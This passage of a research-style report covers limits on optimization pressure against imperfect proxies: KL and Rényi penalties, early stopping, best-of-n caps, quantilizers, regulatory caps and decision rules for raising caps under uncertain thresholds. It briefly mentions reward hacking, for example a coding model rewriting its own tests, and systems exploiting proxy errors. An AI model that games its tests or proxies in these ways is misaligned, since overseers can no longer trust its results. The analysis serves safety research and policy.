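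Kwa and colleagues do not expect training with a KL penalty to usually produce the near-zero solution, but they worry more about a fixed cap on KL divergence. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. Once it reaches the cap, it can still raise its score by making the rare exploits more extreme and lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. They think true quality would then probably end up near the reference level, though this argument rests on a toy model.

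Limiting optimization can still be necessary when errors are thin-tailed, because the errors may depend on quality. Suppose the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only in mediocre answers. Mediocre answers then get the highest scores, and stronger selection picks more of them. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why over-optimization appears in experiments even though the reward models they tested looked thin-tailed.

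A different measure of distance can close part of this gap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that more heavily penalize making a rare output much more common. In the example of the faulty counter, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats for the first recommender and 18.4 for the second, which had the smaller KL divergence. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget prevents the proxy reward from growing without limit for a class of tails that can be heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. The proof does not show that the target improves.

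KL penalties can also fail without a heavy tail. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses training on automatically checkable answers, where a model may collapse onto too few strategies. Under the usual KL penalty, the model ends up weighting each strategy by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty's strength. If two strategies start out equally common and one earns one point more, a penalty of strength 1 leaves them at 73 and 27 per cent, while a penalty of strength 0.2 leaves the lower-reward one below 1 per cent. According to the paper, two other common penalties also fail because large rewards overwhelm them.

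The reference policy can also be the weak point. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference that has learned to imitate a trusted person. Suppose the imitator has seen 10,000 of the person's choices and gives a probability of one in 10,000 to something the person would never do. A system that always does it diverges from the imitator by only 9.2 nats, although its divergence from the real person would be infinite. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that withholds probability from anything the person might never do. Such an imitator may rule out so much, however, that no policy stays within the divergence limit.

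### Stopping early and limiting the number of candidates

Early stopping does not need a reference policy. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from the geometry of rewards. It uses θ, the developer's upper bound on the angle between proxy and target, and stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. If θ is 10 degrees, training continues until the gain falls to 17 per cent of the steepest possible rate. At 30 degrees it stops at 50 per cent, and at 60 degrees it stops at 87 per cent, which may be almost as soon as training begins.

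The rule gives up so much reward on average because it stops training when going further would make one possible target worse, even though most of the others would still improve. To apply the rule, the developer must also know how often the system takes each action in each situation, and in a large system can only estimate this from sample runs.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ by comparing the proxy with an expensive but reliable evaluation, such as expert judgement. The comparison has to include behaviour on which the two disagree. A developer who compares them only on ordinary behaviour may miss actions nobody has seen yet, such as a coding model rewriting its own tests, and so underestimate θ.

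A limit on best-of-n selection is much easier to apply, since the developer sets n directly. Aouad and colleagues use the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Unlike a KL budget, the limit also guarantees that selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, because an answer must be among the n candidates to be chosen. If one answer in a million is disastrous, picking from 16 candidates raises the risk to at most 16 in a million, however wrong the proxy is.

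That guarantee covers one round of selection. If the developer trains the model on the winning answers and then picks from 16 again, the factor becomes 16 × 16 = 256. After five rounds it exceeds a million, and the guarantee no longer limits the probability of an answer that began at one in a million. A cap on n therefore has to count every stage of selection by the proxy, including the choice between finished models.

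### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that builds this kind of guarantee into the system's choices. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human experts would do. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its trusted probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) shows that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This is because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

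Suppose the platform's human editors have prepared 1,000 evening line-ups, all equally likely. Their proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and measure the benefit correctly, except that one line-up does 500 units of harm that its score does not include. Nobody knows which one it is. In the worst case, it has the highest score.

| Fraction q | Average score | Highest chance of the harmful line-up | Guaranteed average result |
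|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the editors) | 50 | 0.1% | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 10% | 49.5 |
| 0.001 (take the top score) | 99.95 | 100% | −400 |

Moderate selection gives by far the best guarantee. If the harm were 5 units instead of 500, the best q would be 0.01. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the trusted distribution, far more than the 0.15 nats of the recommender that exploited the faulty counter. But the quantilizer can make no outcome more than ten times as likely, whereas that recommender made one outcome ten million times as likely.

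The method depends heavily on the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is probably safe, and asks where trusted distributions would come from. If the editors choose something harmful on 10 per cent of evenings, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so every time. Copying experts is also less useful when the system has to act in situations the experts never faced.

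Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too, as MIRI notes. Suppose the editors schedule a very late film on one night in ten, and viewers come to harm only after five such nights in a row. The editors have a one in 100,000 chance of scheduling late films on all five nights of any given run. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each night can schedule a late film every time, which makes harm 100,000 times as likely as under the editors, rather than at most 10 times. Ranking whole five-night plans instead restores the bound. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an independence assumption about how costs arise.

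Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization has the best available guarantee when the proxy can overstate performance without limit but can understate it only by a bounded amount. If only the overstatement is bounded, either copying the trusted behaviour or maximizing the proxy has a better guarantee. If neither is bounded, only copying has any guarantee.

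Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, where agents learned from human demonstrations to drive a car up a hill, hop forward and play video pinball. The quantilizers beat an agent trained to maximize the proxy in all three. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The learned quantilizers only approximate the ideal ones, and they had a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations to learn from.

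Developers also object that limiting optimization reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that optimizing less strongly restricts a system's good planning as well as its bad planning, and does not expect the protection to justify the lost performance. It sees more promise in restricting one kind of optimization. In myopic training, for example, a system receives no reward for consequences beyond a short horizon, which removes the incentive for elaborate schemes that would bring rewards later. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that over-optimization was less severe in agents trained to be short-sighted. Whether the objection holds for a given system depends on the harm at stake. In the line-up example, q = 0.1 lowers the average score by five points compared with the maximizer, which is a small sacrifice for protection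 against a loss of 500.

### Limits that a regulator can check from outside

All of these limits depend on information the developer holds, so a regulator may prefer a limit it can verify from invoices, technical documents or the public behaviour of a service.

*Training-compute thresholds* apply extra rules to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Total compute doesn't measure the pressure on a particular proxy, though it is related to capability, and in experiments by Pan and colleagues larger networks found harmful strategies that smaller ones missed. One developer could use 10²⁶ operations to teach a model to predict text and hardly any to raise watch time. Another could use 10²⁴ in total, half of them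 to raise watch time, and be far below the threshold. The count also leaves out selection among outputs after training.

Technical progress changes which models a fixed compute threshold covers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the cost of training a model to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware, which brings more developers above the threshold, and the rest came from better algorithms, which let equally capable models stay below it. A compute threshold is more useful for deciding which developers to inspect than for limiting how hard they optimize.

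*Bans on ranking signals* forbid a platform from using certain inputs, such as watch time or a viewer's late-night activity. They change the proxy but not the optimization pressure. If the platform replaces watch time with the share of each clip that viewers finish, and the two signals are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, selecting just as hard on the new signal achieves 90 per cent of the old gain in watch time. A ban therefore works best when the forbidden signal has no close substitute, or when the harm depends on the signal itself. For example, a recommender that cannot detect who is awake at 2 a.m. is less able to exploit them.

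*Limits on update frequency* restrict how often a platform may replace its ranking model, which reduces the number of rounds of selection, one part of optimization pressure. Suppose a platform tests 120 candidate models a year, whose effects on watch time vary randomly with a standard deviation of one unit. Choosing the best of 10 each month gains about 18 units a year if the gains add up, while choosing the best of all 120 once a year gains about 2.6. The limit also gives slow harms time to appear before the next change, which is necessary for the correction loop to work when its readings come late. The platform can get around the limit by training each version for longer or by letting one version adapt to viewers continuously, in which case the regulator has to define what counts as an update. Regulators would also have to exempt rollbacks, or the rule would keep a harmful model in place.

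*Limits on the share of decisions* allow one metric to govern only part of what a system decides. They restrict how widely the proxy applies, but not how hard the platform pushes it there. In the smooth world, suppose the platform ranks half its clips by watch time at x = 10 and applies no pressure to the rest. If the two halves simply add up, net well-being is 20, compared with 35 at x = 5 across all clips. Share limits work much better for harms that depend on reach. A local newspaper closes when too many readers leave, and a limit on the recommender's share of local news could keep the number who leave below that point. A platform can weaken the limit by ranking the remaining decisions with a metric that closely tracks the first one.

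### When the legal measure stops tracking its purpose

A cap written into law also relies on a proxy, because the law is meant to prevent harm but officials enforce a number or a definition. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies its title term to legal rules that rely on proxy terms or metrics that fail to serve the rule's purpose. A rule can be *underinclusive*, missing conduct it should cover, or *overinclusive*, catching conduct it should leave alone. Some of each is acceptable. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police find it far easier to apply than an order to drive safely.

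The article's closest parallel to a compute threshold is the American control on computer exports in the 1990s. The government wanted to keep machines that could help design missiles and nuclear weapons out of certain countries. It defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. As ordinary foreign computers became faster, officials raised it to 1,500, then 7,000, then 12,300, and then three times in 2000, to 85,000. By the late 1990s, buyers could link cheap unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine was no longer a good measure of the computing power a buyer could get. The government still used the measure until 2006.

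Definitions can fail as badly as numbers. A 1992 US law required royalties on digital audio recorders, but its definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When music companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not cover the player. Nevada's 2011 definition of an autonomous vehicle was too broad. It included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law.

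Firms also optimize against legal limits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its chips to fall just within the rules and kept selling them there. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, with the legal limit as the metric. The department closed this loophole a year later, and the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

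The simplest remedy the article proposes is to state the law's purpose directly instead of using a proxy, as the Sherman Antitrust Act did when it made agreements in restraint of trade illegal. A platform would then have a duty to avoid harming viewers, which is hard to enforce without measuring harm. Where lawmakers need a proxy, they can identify it as one and add a clause stating the rule's purpose and requiring courts to read every provision in that light. According to the article, there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, though courts have relied on them in important cases.

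It also recommends periodic reviews of whether the measure still serves its purpose, and warns that agencies often treat them as a formality. An agency can act faster by issuing a rule that takes effect immediately and collecting comments afterwards, or by waiving the usual waiting period, as the Commerce Department did in 2023. Courts may strike down such shortcuts if an agency uses them too broadly.

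These remedies would give the platform a rule that limits, say, the number of selection rounds per year and states its purpose as protecting viewers from harm caused by optimization for watch time. The rule would cover any method with an equivalent effect and require a yearly comparison of the limit with an independent measure of well-being. The yearly comparison matters most for revisions. Officials repeatedly raised the export limit because the market had moved, so they knew that the old number no longer worked but not whether the new one was safe.

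## Deciding whether to raise a cap by trial

A regulator who has held the video platform at x = 4 for years without any sign of harm will eventually have to decide whether to allow x = 5. The calculation that gave 4 as the best cap assumed that nobody could change the pressure later. In a trial, the platform can return to 4 if x = 5 turns out badly. How much that helps depends on how soon people would see the harm and whether going back would end it.

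### What a safe record shows when harm is immediate

Suppose first that viewers suffer as soon as the platform crosses the threshold T and that the surveys show it at once. If no harm has appeared, T must be at least as high as the highest pressure tried, as in the stepped-pressure trial. Economists have studied this kind of learning since 1976, when Murray Kemp asked how fast someone should eat a cake of unknown size. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models the climate and the economy with a policymaker who learns about a tipping point by watching how the climate responds in each period. Even with this learning, the possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax and lowered optimal peak warming by up to half a degree.

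The platform learns about the threshold, and risks crossing it, only when it raises the cap higher than ever before. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a manager draws on a reserve that collapses if it falls below an unknown level. The manager risks a collapse, and learns more about where that level lies, only when the reserve falls to a new low.

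Décamps and colleagues also let the reserve fluctuate randomly, which earlier models did not. On the platform, heavy viewing over a holiday weekend might push the pressure to 4.5 without anyone choosing to raise it. If the surveys show no harm, the regulator can rule out a threshold below 4.5.

Because of this kind of learning, the best cap depends on where a system has already been. In *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, Tsur and Zemel analysed wells that salt water permanently ruins once the water table falls below an unknown level. In *Accounting for global warming risks*, they found that uncertainty about such a trigger creates an interval of levels at which the best policy is to stay at the current level. On the platform, if a crossing does permanent damage, the interval runs from 4 to 10. A platform that has always run at 4 should stay there, because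 the next unit is too risky. But a platform that has already run safely at 8 should stay at 8, since viewers would lose 16 units per period if it went back to 4, with no reduction in risk.

Two regulators with the same initial beliefs could therefore be right to set different caps for platforms that differ only in their past levels of optimization pressure. Setting caps this way also rewards a firm that raises its pressure before it is regulated, so a regulator may want to announce early that it won't treat such a record as permission.

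### The step from 4 to 5

Raising the cap from x = 4 to x = 5 increases the benefit to viewers from 32 to 37.5 per period, a gain of 5.5 if the step is safe. The step has a one in eight chance of crossing T, in which case viewers also lose 100, for a net loss of 94.5 per period.

Suppose that a crossing is reversible and that the platform sees the harm after d periods and goes back to 4. If N periods remain in all, the trial pays when

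$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 5.5\,N \;>\; \tfrac{1}{8}\times 94.5\,d, \quad\text{or}\quad N > 2.45\,d$$

If the harm takes five periods to appear, the trial is worthwhile only if the platform has at least 13 periods ahead of it. If crossing the threshold is irreversible, the loss lasts for all N periods. The average loss is then 11.8 per period and the average gain is 4.8, so the trial is not worthwhile over any horizon.

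Each further step pays less, because a safe record raises the chance that the next step crosses T while the extra benefit shrinks:

| Step | Chance of crossing | Gain per period if safe | Loss per period if crossed | Periods that must remain, for each period of detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 12.5% | 5.5 | 94.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 to 6 | 14.3% | 4.5 | 95.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 to 7 | 16.7% | 3.5 | 96.5 | 5.5 |
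| 7 to 8 | 20% | 2.5 | 97.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 to 9 | 25% | 1.5 | 98.5 | 21.9 |
| 9 to 10 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

If the delay is five periods and 40 periods remain, the platform should take the first three steps, wait five periods after each, and stop at 7.

Trials are less attractive to an impatient platform because the possible loss comes first and the gain later. If the horizon is unlimited but the platform values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, the first step is worthwhile only if harm would show within four periods. At 97 per cent, it is worthwhile if harm would show within 17.

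### Repeated trials

Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, analyse a very similar problem. A manager chooses a pollution level in each period. Pollution above a fixed but unknown threshold does damage, which the manager can reverse at some cost. They measure experimentation as the difference between the best pollution level with learning and the best level without it, and find that a higher discount rate reduces experimentation.

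They also find that experimentation does not simply fall as restoration gets more expensive. The platform example suggests why. If crossing the threshold cost nothing, the platform would go straight to x = 10 whether or not it learned anything. If crossing were very expensive, it would stay at 4 in either case. Learning changes the decision only when the cost is between these extremes.

Their computations also suggest that the best sequence of trials can cross the same threshold several times. Suppose the platform tries 6 and viewers suffer. T is now known to lie between 4 and 6, so a move to 5 has an even chance of crossing it again. The move is still worthwhile if more than about 17 periods remain for each period of delay. A regulator who ends all trials after the first crossing may therefore stop too early, provided that the damage ends each time.

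Trials run partly to gain information do not always work better than ordinary management. Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, simulated a lake that receives phosphorus from the surrounding land. Above a critical concentration, the lake starts recycling the phosphorus it already holds. The managers know this threshold is either 0.2 or 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Passive and active managers both update their beliefs after each reading, but only the active ones choose phosphorus releases partly to learn.

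When managers thought there was less than about a 40 per cent chance that the threshold was low, no experiment was worthwhile. When they thought a low and a high threshold equally likely, the best experiment was to allow more phosphorus than passive managers would at middling concentrations, and less at very low or high ones. The expected advantage of active learning was always small. In 1,000 simulations of each case, active managers did better than passive ones 89 per cent of the time if the threshold was actually high, but only 45 per cent if it was low. Bond and Loomis think the extra pollution from bold experiments probably explains the poor result.

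The advantage may also be small because passive managers learned nearly as much from random variation in phosphorus. In example runs, both kinds of manager identified the true threshold within 19 to 31 periods. A platform that holds its pressure steady has no such variation to learn from, so deliberate trials could matter more there. The result comes from one set of parameters and only two possible thresholds, and Bond and Loomis warn against generalizing from it.

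### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

If crossing the threshold does permanent damage, there can be a reason to wait even when raising the cap looks good on average. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision maker who expects to learn more should count the value of keeping the choice open, which economists call *option value*. Comparing only average outcomes ignores this value and leads to irreversible choices too often.

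Suppose that crossing T harms viewers by 30 units per period instead of 100, but permanently. Raising the pressure from 4 to 5 then has a seven in eight chance of gaining 5.5 per period and a one in eight chance of losing 24.5, for an average gain of 1.75 per period, or 175 units over 100 periods. If researchers will report in five periods whether T lies below 5, the platform can wait and raise the pressure only if it is safe. This gains an average of 4.8 per period over the remaining 95 periods, or 457 units, so the option to wait is worth 282 units. Waiting would still be better if the report took 60 periods.

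Such values can be large in practice. Danziger and Plantinga (2025) found large option values for delaying irreversible decisions to abandon damaged properties.

The option-value argument for waiting works only if information arrives in the meantime. If the only way to find out whether 5 is safe is to run the platform at 5, nobody learns anything by waiting, and the average gain of 1.75 is a sound reason to go ahead. A regulator who cites option value should therefore be able to name the study or outside evidence it is waiting for and say roughly when it will arrive.

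Delay can also close off options. If viewers move to an unregulated rival while the regulator waits and never come back, raising the cap and waiting are both partly irreversible, and the regulator has to compare the two losses. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When the platform can choose any level of optimization pressure and learns by raising it, as in the model by Groeneveld and colleagues, the prospect of learning can be a reason to apply more pressure now.

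### When harm comes late

So far, the platform has known how long harm takes to appear after it crosses the threshold. If that delay is random, a record without harm at the present pressure no longer proves that the pressure is safe, because the threshold may already have been crossed. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, work out what a planner should do in that case. Their planner controls a stock, such as greenhouse gases in the air or the number of people infected in an epidemic. Exceeding an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. The planner sees the arrival but not the trigger. Once the catastrophe is triggered, cutting the stock can reduce the damage but can't prevent the catastrophe.

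They define the *legacy* of the past as the probability that earlier increases have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived yet. Suppose the platform has moved from 4 to 5, and that a triggered harm has a constant chance of arriving at any moment, with an average delay of 10 periods. After t periods without harm, the legacy is

$$\pi_t = \frac{\tfrac18 e^{-t/10}}{\tfrac78 + \tfrac18 e^{-t/10}}$$

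It starts at 12.5 per cent and falls to 5 per cent after 10 periods, 1.9 per cent after 20 and 0.7 per cent after 30.

The legacy depends on the speed of past increases as well as their size. Suppose two platforms both raise pressure from 4 to 8 in steps of one unit without visible harm, one taking a step every period and the other every 30 periods. On reaching 8, the fast platform has a legacy of 46 per cent and the slow one 21 per cent. Ten clean periods later, the figures are 24 and 9 per cent. An auditor who checked only the current pressure and the safe record would treat the two platforms the same.

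What to do about a high legacy depends on two benchmark levels. Liski and Salanié call the first QE. It is the level at which a planner who knew that nothing had been triggered would stop experimenting. The second, QD, is the level to aim for if a catastrophe is certain to come. Their rule for where to stop experimenting combines the two considerations:

$$M = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\rho}\Big[(1-\pi)\,h\,D + \pi\,D'\Big]$$

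Here M is the net gain from a slightly higher stock, α is the rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives, and ρ is the discount rate. D is the damage from the catastrophe, h is the chance per unit of stock that the next small increase triggers the catastrophe, and D′ is how much the damage grows per unit of stock in place when the catastrophe arrives. The first term in brackets is the risk of a new trigger, and the second is the risk of making a pending catastrophe worse.

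If retreating hardly reduces the damage, QE lies below QD and the best policy is fatalistic. Suppose the platform at 8 discounts the future at 10 per cent per period, so that α and ρ are equal, and the damage to viewers is a fixed 25 per period forever. A small increase in pressure would gain 2 per period for each unit added. With no legacy, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.25 × 25, or 3.1, so the platform should stay at 8. With the fast platform's legacy of 46 per cent, the expected loss would be only 1.7, because the harm may be coming anyway, and the platform should go higher. In Liski and Salanié's simulated epidemic, a planner who puts a high weight on the economy stops at an infection level of 50 if there is no legacy, and at up to 110 as the legacy approaches certainty.

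If retreating reduces the damage enough, QD lies below QE and a high legacy calls for caution. Suppose instead that the lasting harm is large, and that each unit of pressure in place when it arrives makes viewers worse off by a further 8 per period from then on. Discounted at 10 per cent, that is a loss of 80. If the platform has triggered the harm, it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any period, so each unit of pressure does 8π of harm per period on average. At x = 8 the last unit brings a benefit of 2, so the platform should stay there only if π is below 25 per cent. The slow platform can stay, but the fast one should cut its pressure to about 6.3.

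It should then raise the pressure again. While no harm appears, the legacy falls, and so does the expected cost of each unit. The fast platform would be at 7.2 after five periods and back at 8 after nearly ten. Given its beliefs about the threshold at higher levels, it has no reason to go beyond 8. Liski and Salanié prove that in the cautious case a planner whose past record is above QE may retreat but returns to the record and never exceeds it. A planner with a lower record ends up at QE. The size of the legacy affects how deep and long the retreat is, but not either end point. In the epidemic simulation, a planner who puts a high weight on lives begins with a complete lockdown and then relaxes it until infections are back at their starting level.

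An AI company that pauses after an incident and later resumes may be acting consistently if it has waited long enough for the legacy to fall. Rivalry can produce a similar pattern for other reasons. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a research race in which results arrive with a lag, and finds that competitors alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks. Without the lag, they invest steadily until they lose enough confidence in the project, then stop for good.

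Liski and Salanié suggest that legacy beliefs could explain why Sweden was lenient early in the Covid-19 pandemic while Finland and Norway were strict. They offer this explanation after the event and do not test it. They prove their results for a model with one planner, a constant arrival rate and no early signs of trouble, but a platform with good surveys may see some signs before the full harm arrives.

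Developers can also abuse the fatalistic case. A developer that wants to continue has an incentive to believe that the damage is already done and that stopping would change nothing. The argument for continuing depends on the second claim, so a regulator should ask the developer for evidence that lower pressure would not reduce the harm. If going back could cancel the harm, as the reversible version of the platform assumes, the case for doing so would be stronger than in Liski and Salanié's model.

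### How to run a trial

Raising the cap in small steps locates the threshold T more precisely. If T is 7.5, a platform that moves one unit at a time crosses T on the way to 8 and goes back to 7, where the benefit is 45.5. A platform that goes straight from 4 to 8 learns only that T lies between 4 and 8, so it has to return to 4, where the benefit is 32, or search again and perhaps cross T again. Small steps require a separate wait after each one. They don't reduce the platform's loss from crossing T, which is about 100 per period however far it overshoots, but if damage grows with the size of the overshoot, they limit that damage as well.

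The wait has to be longer than the average detection delay. If that delay is 10 periods, a triggered harm still has a 37 per cent chance of being undetected after 10 periods. Waiting three times the average cuts that chance to 5 per cent. Underestimating the delay is dangerous. A regulator who assumes an average of 10 periods will calculate that the legacy of the step from 4 to 5 has fallen to 0.7 per cent after 30 periods, but if the true average is 50, it is still 7.3 per cent. The regulator should base the wait on the slowest plausible harm and count from the most recent increase. Better monitoring shortens the wait. In *Timing, uncertainty, and opportunity cost*, Donovan, Bair and colleagues (2026) studied water releases meant to protect a threatened native fish in the Colorado River. They found that delayed effects can make the releases less cost-effective, while targeted monitoring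 and experiments can make them more so.

Running the trial on a small population reduces its cost far more than careful timing does. If only a share s of viewers takes part, the step from 4 to 5 pays when

$$N > (1 + 1.45\,s)\,d$$

If the platform runs the trial on one per cent of viewers, it needs barely more than d periods ahead of it for the trial to be worthwhile. A trial this small can be worthwhile even if the harm is permanent. If the harm stays within the one per cent, the expected loss is about 0.12 per period averaged over all viewers, while the expected gain from learning that 5 is safe is 4.8. *Forecasting and Decision for Multiple Ecosystems* (2017), a draft book chapter, explores the same idea for lakes, where managers might experiment on a few to learn the threshold and protect the rest.

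The method works only if the test group has the same threshold as everyone else. Like any pilot, it also misses harms that depend on scale. Test group members bear the risk for everyone else, so they should know about it and agree to it, but most users in online experiments do not.

The platform also needs a tested way to reverse an increase. Suppose 100 periods remain, harm becomes visible after five, and the damage may continue after the pressure is lowered. The step from 4 to 5 is still worth taking if the chance of such lasting damage is below about 38 per cent. The limit falls to 24 per cent for the step from 5 to 6 and 5 per cent for the step from 7 to 8. The platform therefore has to be more certain that it can reverse an increase as it gets closer to its best pressure.

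The platform can easily rehearse a rollback by restoring the old recommender for some viewers while optimization pressure is still at a safe level. It can then check how long the change takes, whether any part of the system keeps using the new model, and whether managers will accept the loss of watch time. It can't use a rehearsal to check whether viewers would recover from a harm that hasn't happened yet. The best evidence on recovery comes from small test groups that crossed a threshold and were followed for long enough after the platform lowered the pressure again.

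## Choosing a policy when the shape is unknown

The calculations about trials assumed that the platform has a threshold, but a regulator usually doesn't know whether it does. At x = 4, the regulator cannot tell from the surveys whether divergence is smooth or has a threshold. If it is smooth, holding the platform at 4 gives viewers a well-being of 30.4 per period when they could have 41.7, a loss of 11.3. If there is a threshold, letting the platform run at 8.33, the pressure that would be best if divergence were smooth, leaves viewers with an average well-being of −5.6.

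### Putting a probability on each world

Suppose for now that the regulator must choose one pressure and keep it. Let p be the probability of the threshold world. For pressures from 4 to 12, expected well-being is

$$W(x) = 10x - 0.5x^2 - (1-p)\,0.1x^2 - p\cdot 100\cdot\frac{x-4}{8}$$

and it is highest at

$$x = \frac{10 - 12.5p}{1.2 - 0.2p}$$

or at 4, if the formula gives less than 4.

| Probability of the threshold world | Best pressure |
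|---|---|
| 0 | 8.33 |
| 10% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 6.5 |
| 30% | 5.5 |
| 44% or more | 4 |

The regulator should reduce the pressure by almost two units if the chance of a threshold is 20 per cent, and act as if the threshold were certain if the chance is 44 per cent.

It is hard to estimate p. Four of the nine faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues tested led to a sudden break. Using that frequency, 44 per cent, as p would keep the platform at a pressure of 4. Gao and colleagues saw no breaks in their language-model experiments, which would suggest a p near zero and a pressure above 8. Neither group sampled video recommenders, and Pan and colleagues chose proxies they knew to be faulty.

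Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise this objection to estimates of catastrophic AI risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI risk have neither a class of similar past events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. On the platform, a forecaster who says 1 per cent would recommend a pressure of 8.2, and one who says 50 per cent would recommend 4.

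Giving every possibility equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. With two worlds, equal weights mean p = 50 per cent and a pressure of 4. If the smooth world is split into one where viewers get bored and one where they get angry, with the same loss in each, equal weights give p = 33 per cent and a pressure of 5.1, even though there is no new evidence.

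Still, a regulator who refuses to name a probability implies one by choosing a policy. Under these curves, a pressure of 8 is best only if p is about 4 per cent, so a regulator can fairly ask a developer who proposes 8 why a threshold is that unlikely.

### Judging a policy by its worst case or its worst regret

Other rules don't use p. Under the *maximin* rule, the regulator finds the worst result that each pressure could bring and picks the pressure whose worst result is best. On the platform, that pressure is 4.14, which gives an average well-being of 31.1 in both worlds. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, finds that this rule is often too conservative. Maximin would keep the platform near 4 even if everyone agreed that the chance of a threshold was one in a thousand.

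*Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the true shape. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the regulator picks the pressure whose largest possible regret is smallest. The platform's regret is 0.6(x − 8.33)² in the smooth world. In the threshold world, its regret averaged over the possible values of T is 0.5x² + 2.5x − 18. The two are equal at x = 4.97.

| Rule | Pressure | Well-being, smooth world | Average well-being, threshold world | Worst regret |
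|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if smooth | 8.33 | 41.7 | −5.6 | 37.6 |
| Expected value, p = 20% | 6.47 | 39.6 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| Minimax regret | 4.97 | 34.9 | 25.2 | 6.8 |
| Maximin | 4.14 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 10.6 |
| Act as if there is a threshold | 4 | 30.4 | 32 | 11.3 |

The minimax regret choice depends on which options the regulator considers. Suppose it considers only two pressures, 4 and 5. The worst regret of 4 is 4.6, in the smooth world, and the worst regret of 5 is 7, in the threshold world, so the rule picks 4. Now a developer proposes 8.33 as well. The rule would not pick 8.33, since its worst regret is 37.6. But adding it raises the best available result in the smooth world, so the worst regret of 4 rises to 11.3 while that of 5 stays at 7, and the rule switches to 5. A developer who wants a looser cap could therefore gain by proposing an extreme option that it expects the regulator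 to reject.

The answer also depends on how the regulator describes the unknown. The figure of 4.97 comes from treating the threshold world as one possibility with an average loss. If the regulator also declines to assign probabilities to T, each value of T becomes a separate world, and any pressure above 4 has a regret of up to 100 because T could lie just below it. The rule then gives a pressure of 4, where the worst regret is 18. Raising the assumed loss from a crossing from 100 to 200 lowers the original figure from 4.97 to 4.47. The regulator therefore avoids choosing p but has to choose the list of worlds and the bounds on each, which can be just as arbitrary.

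The worst regret of 6.8 is also the most that learning the shape could be worth per period, whatever p is, to a regulator who would then hold the best fixed pressure for that shape. Research that costs more than that isn't worth buying just to learn the shape.

### Testing one policy in many possible worlds

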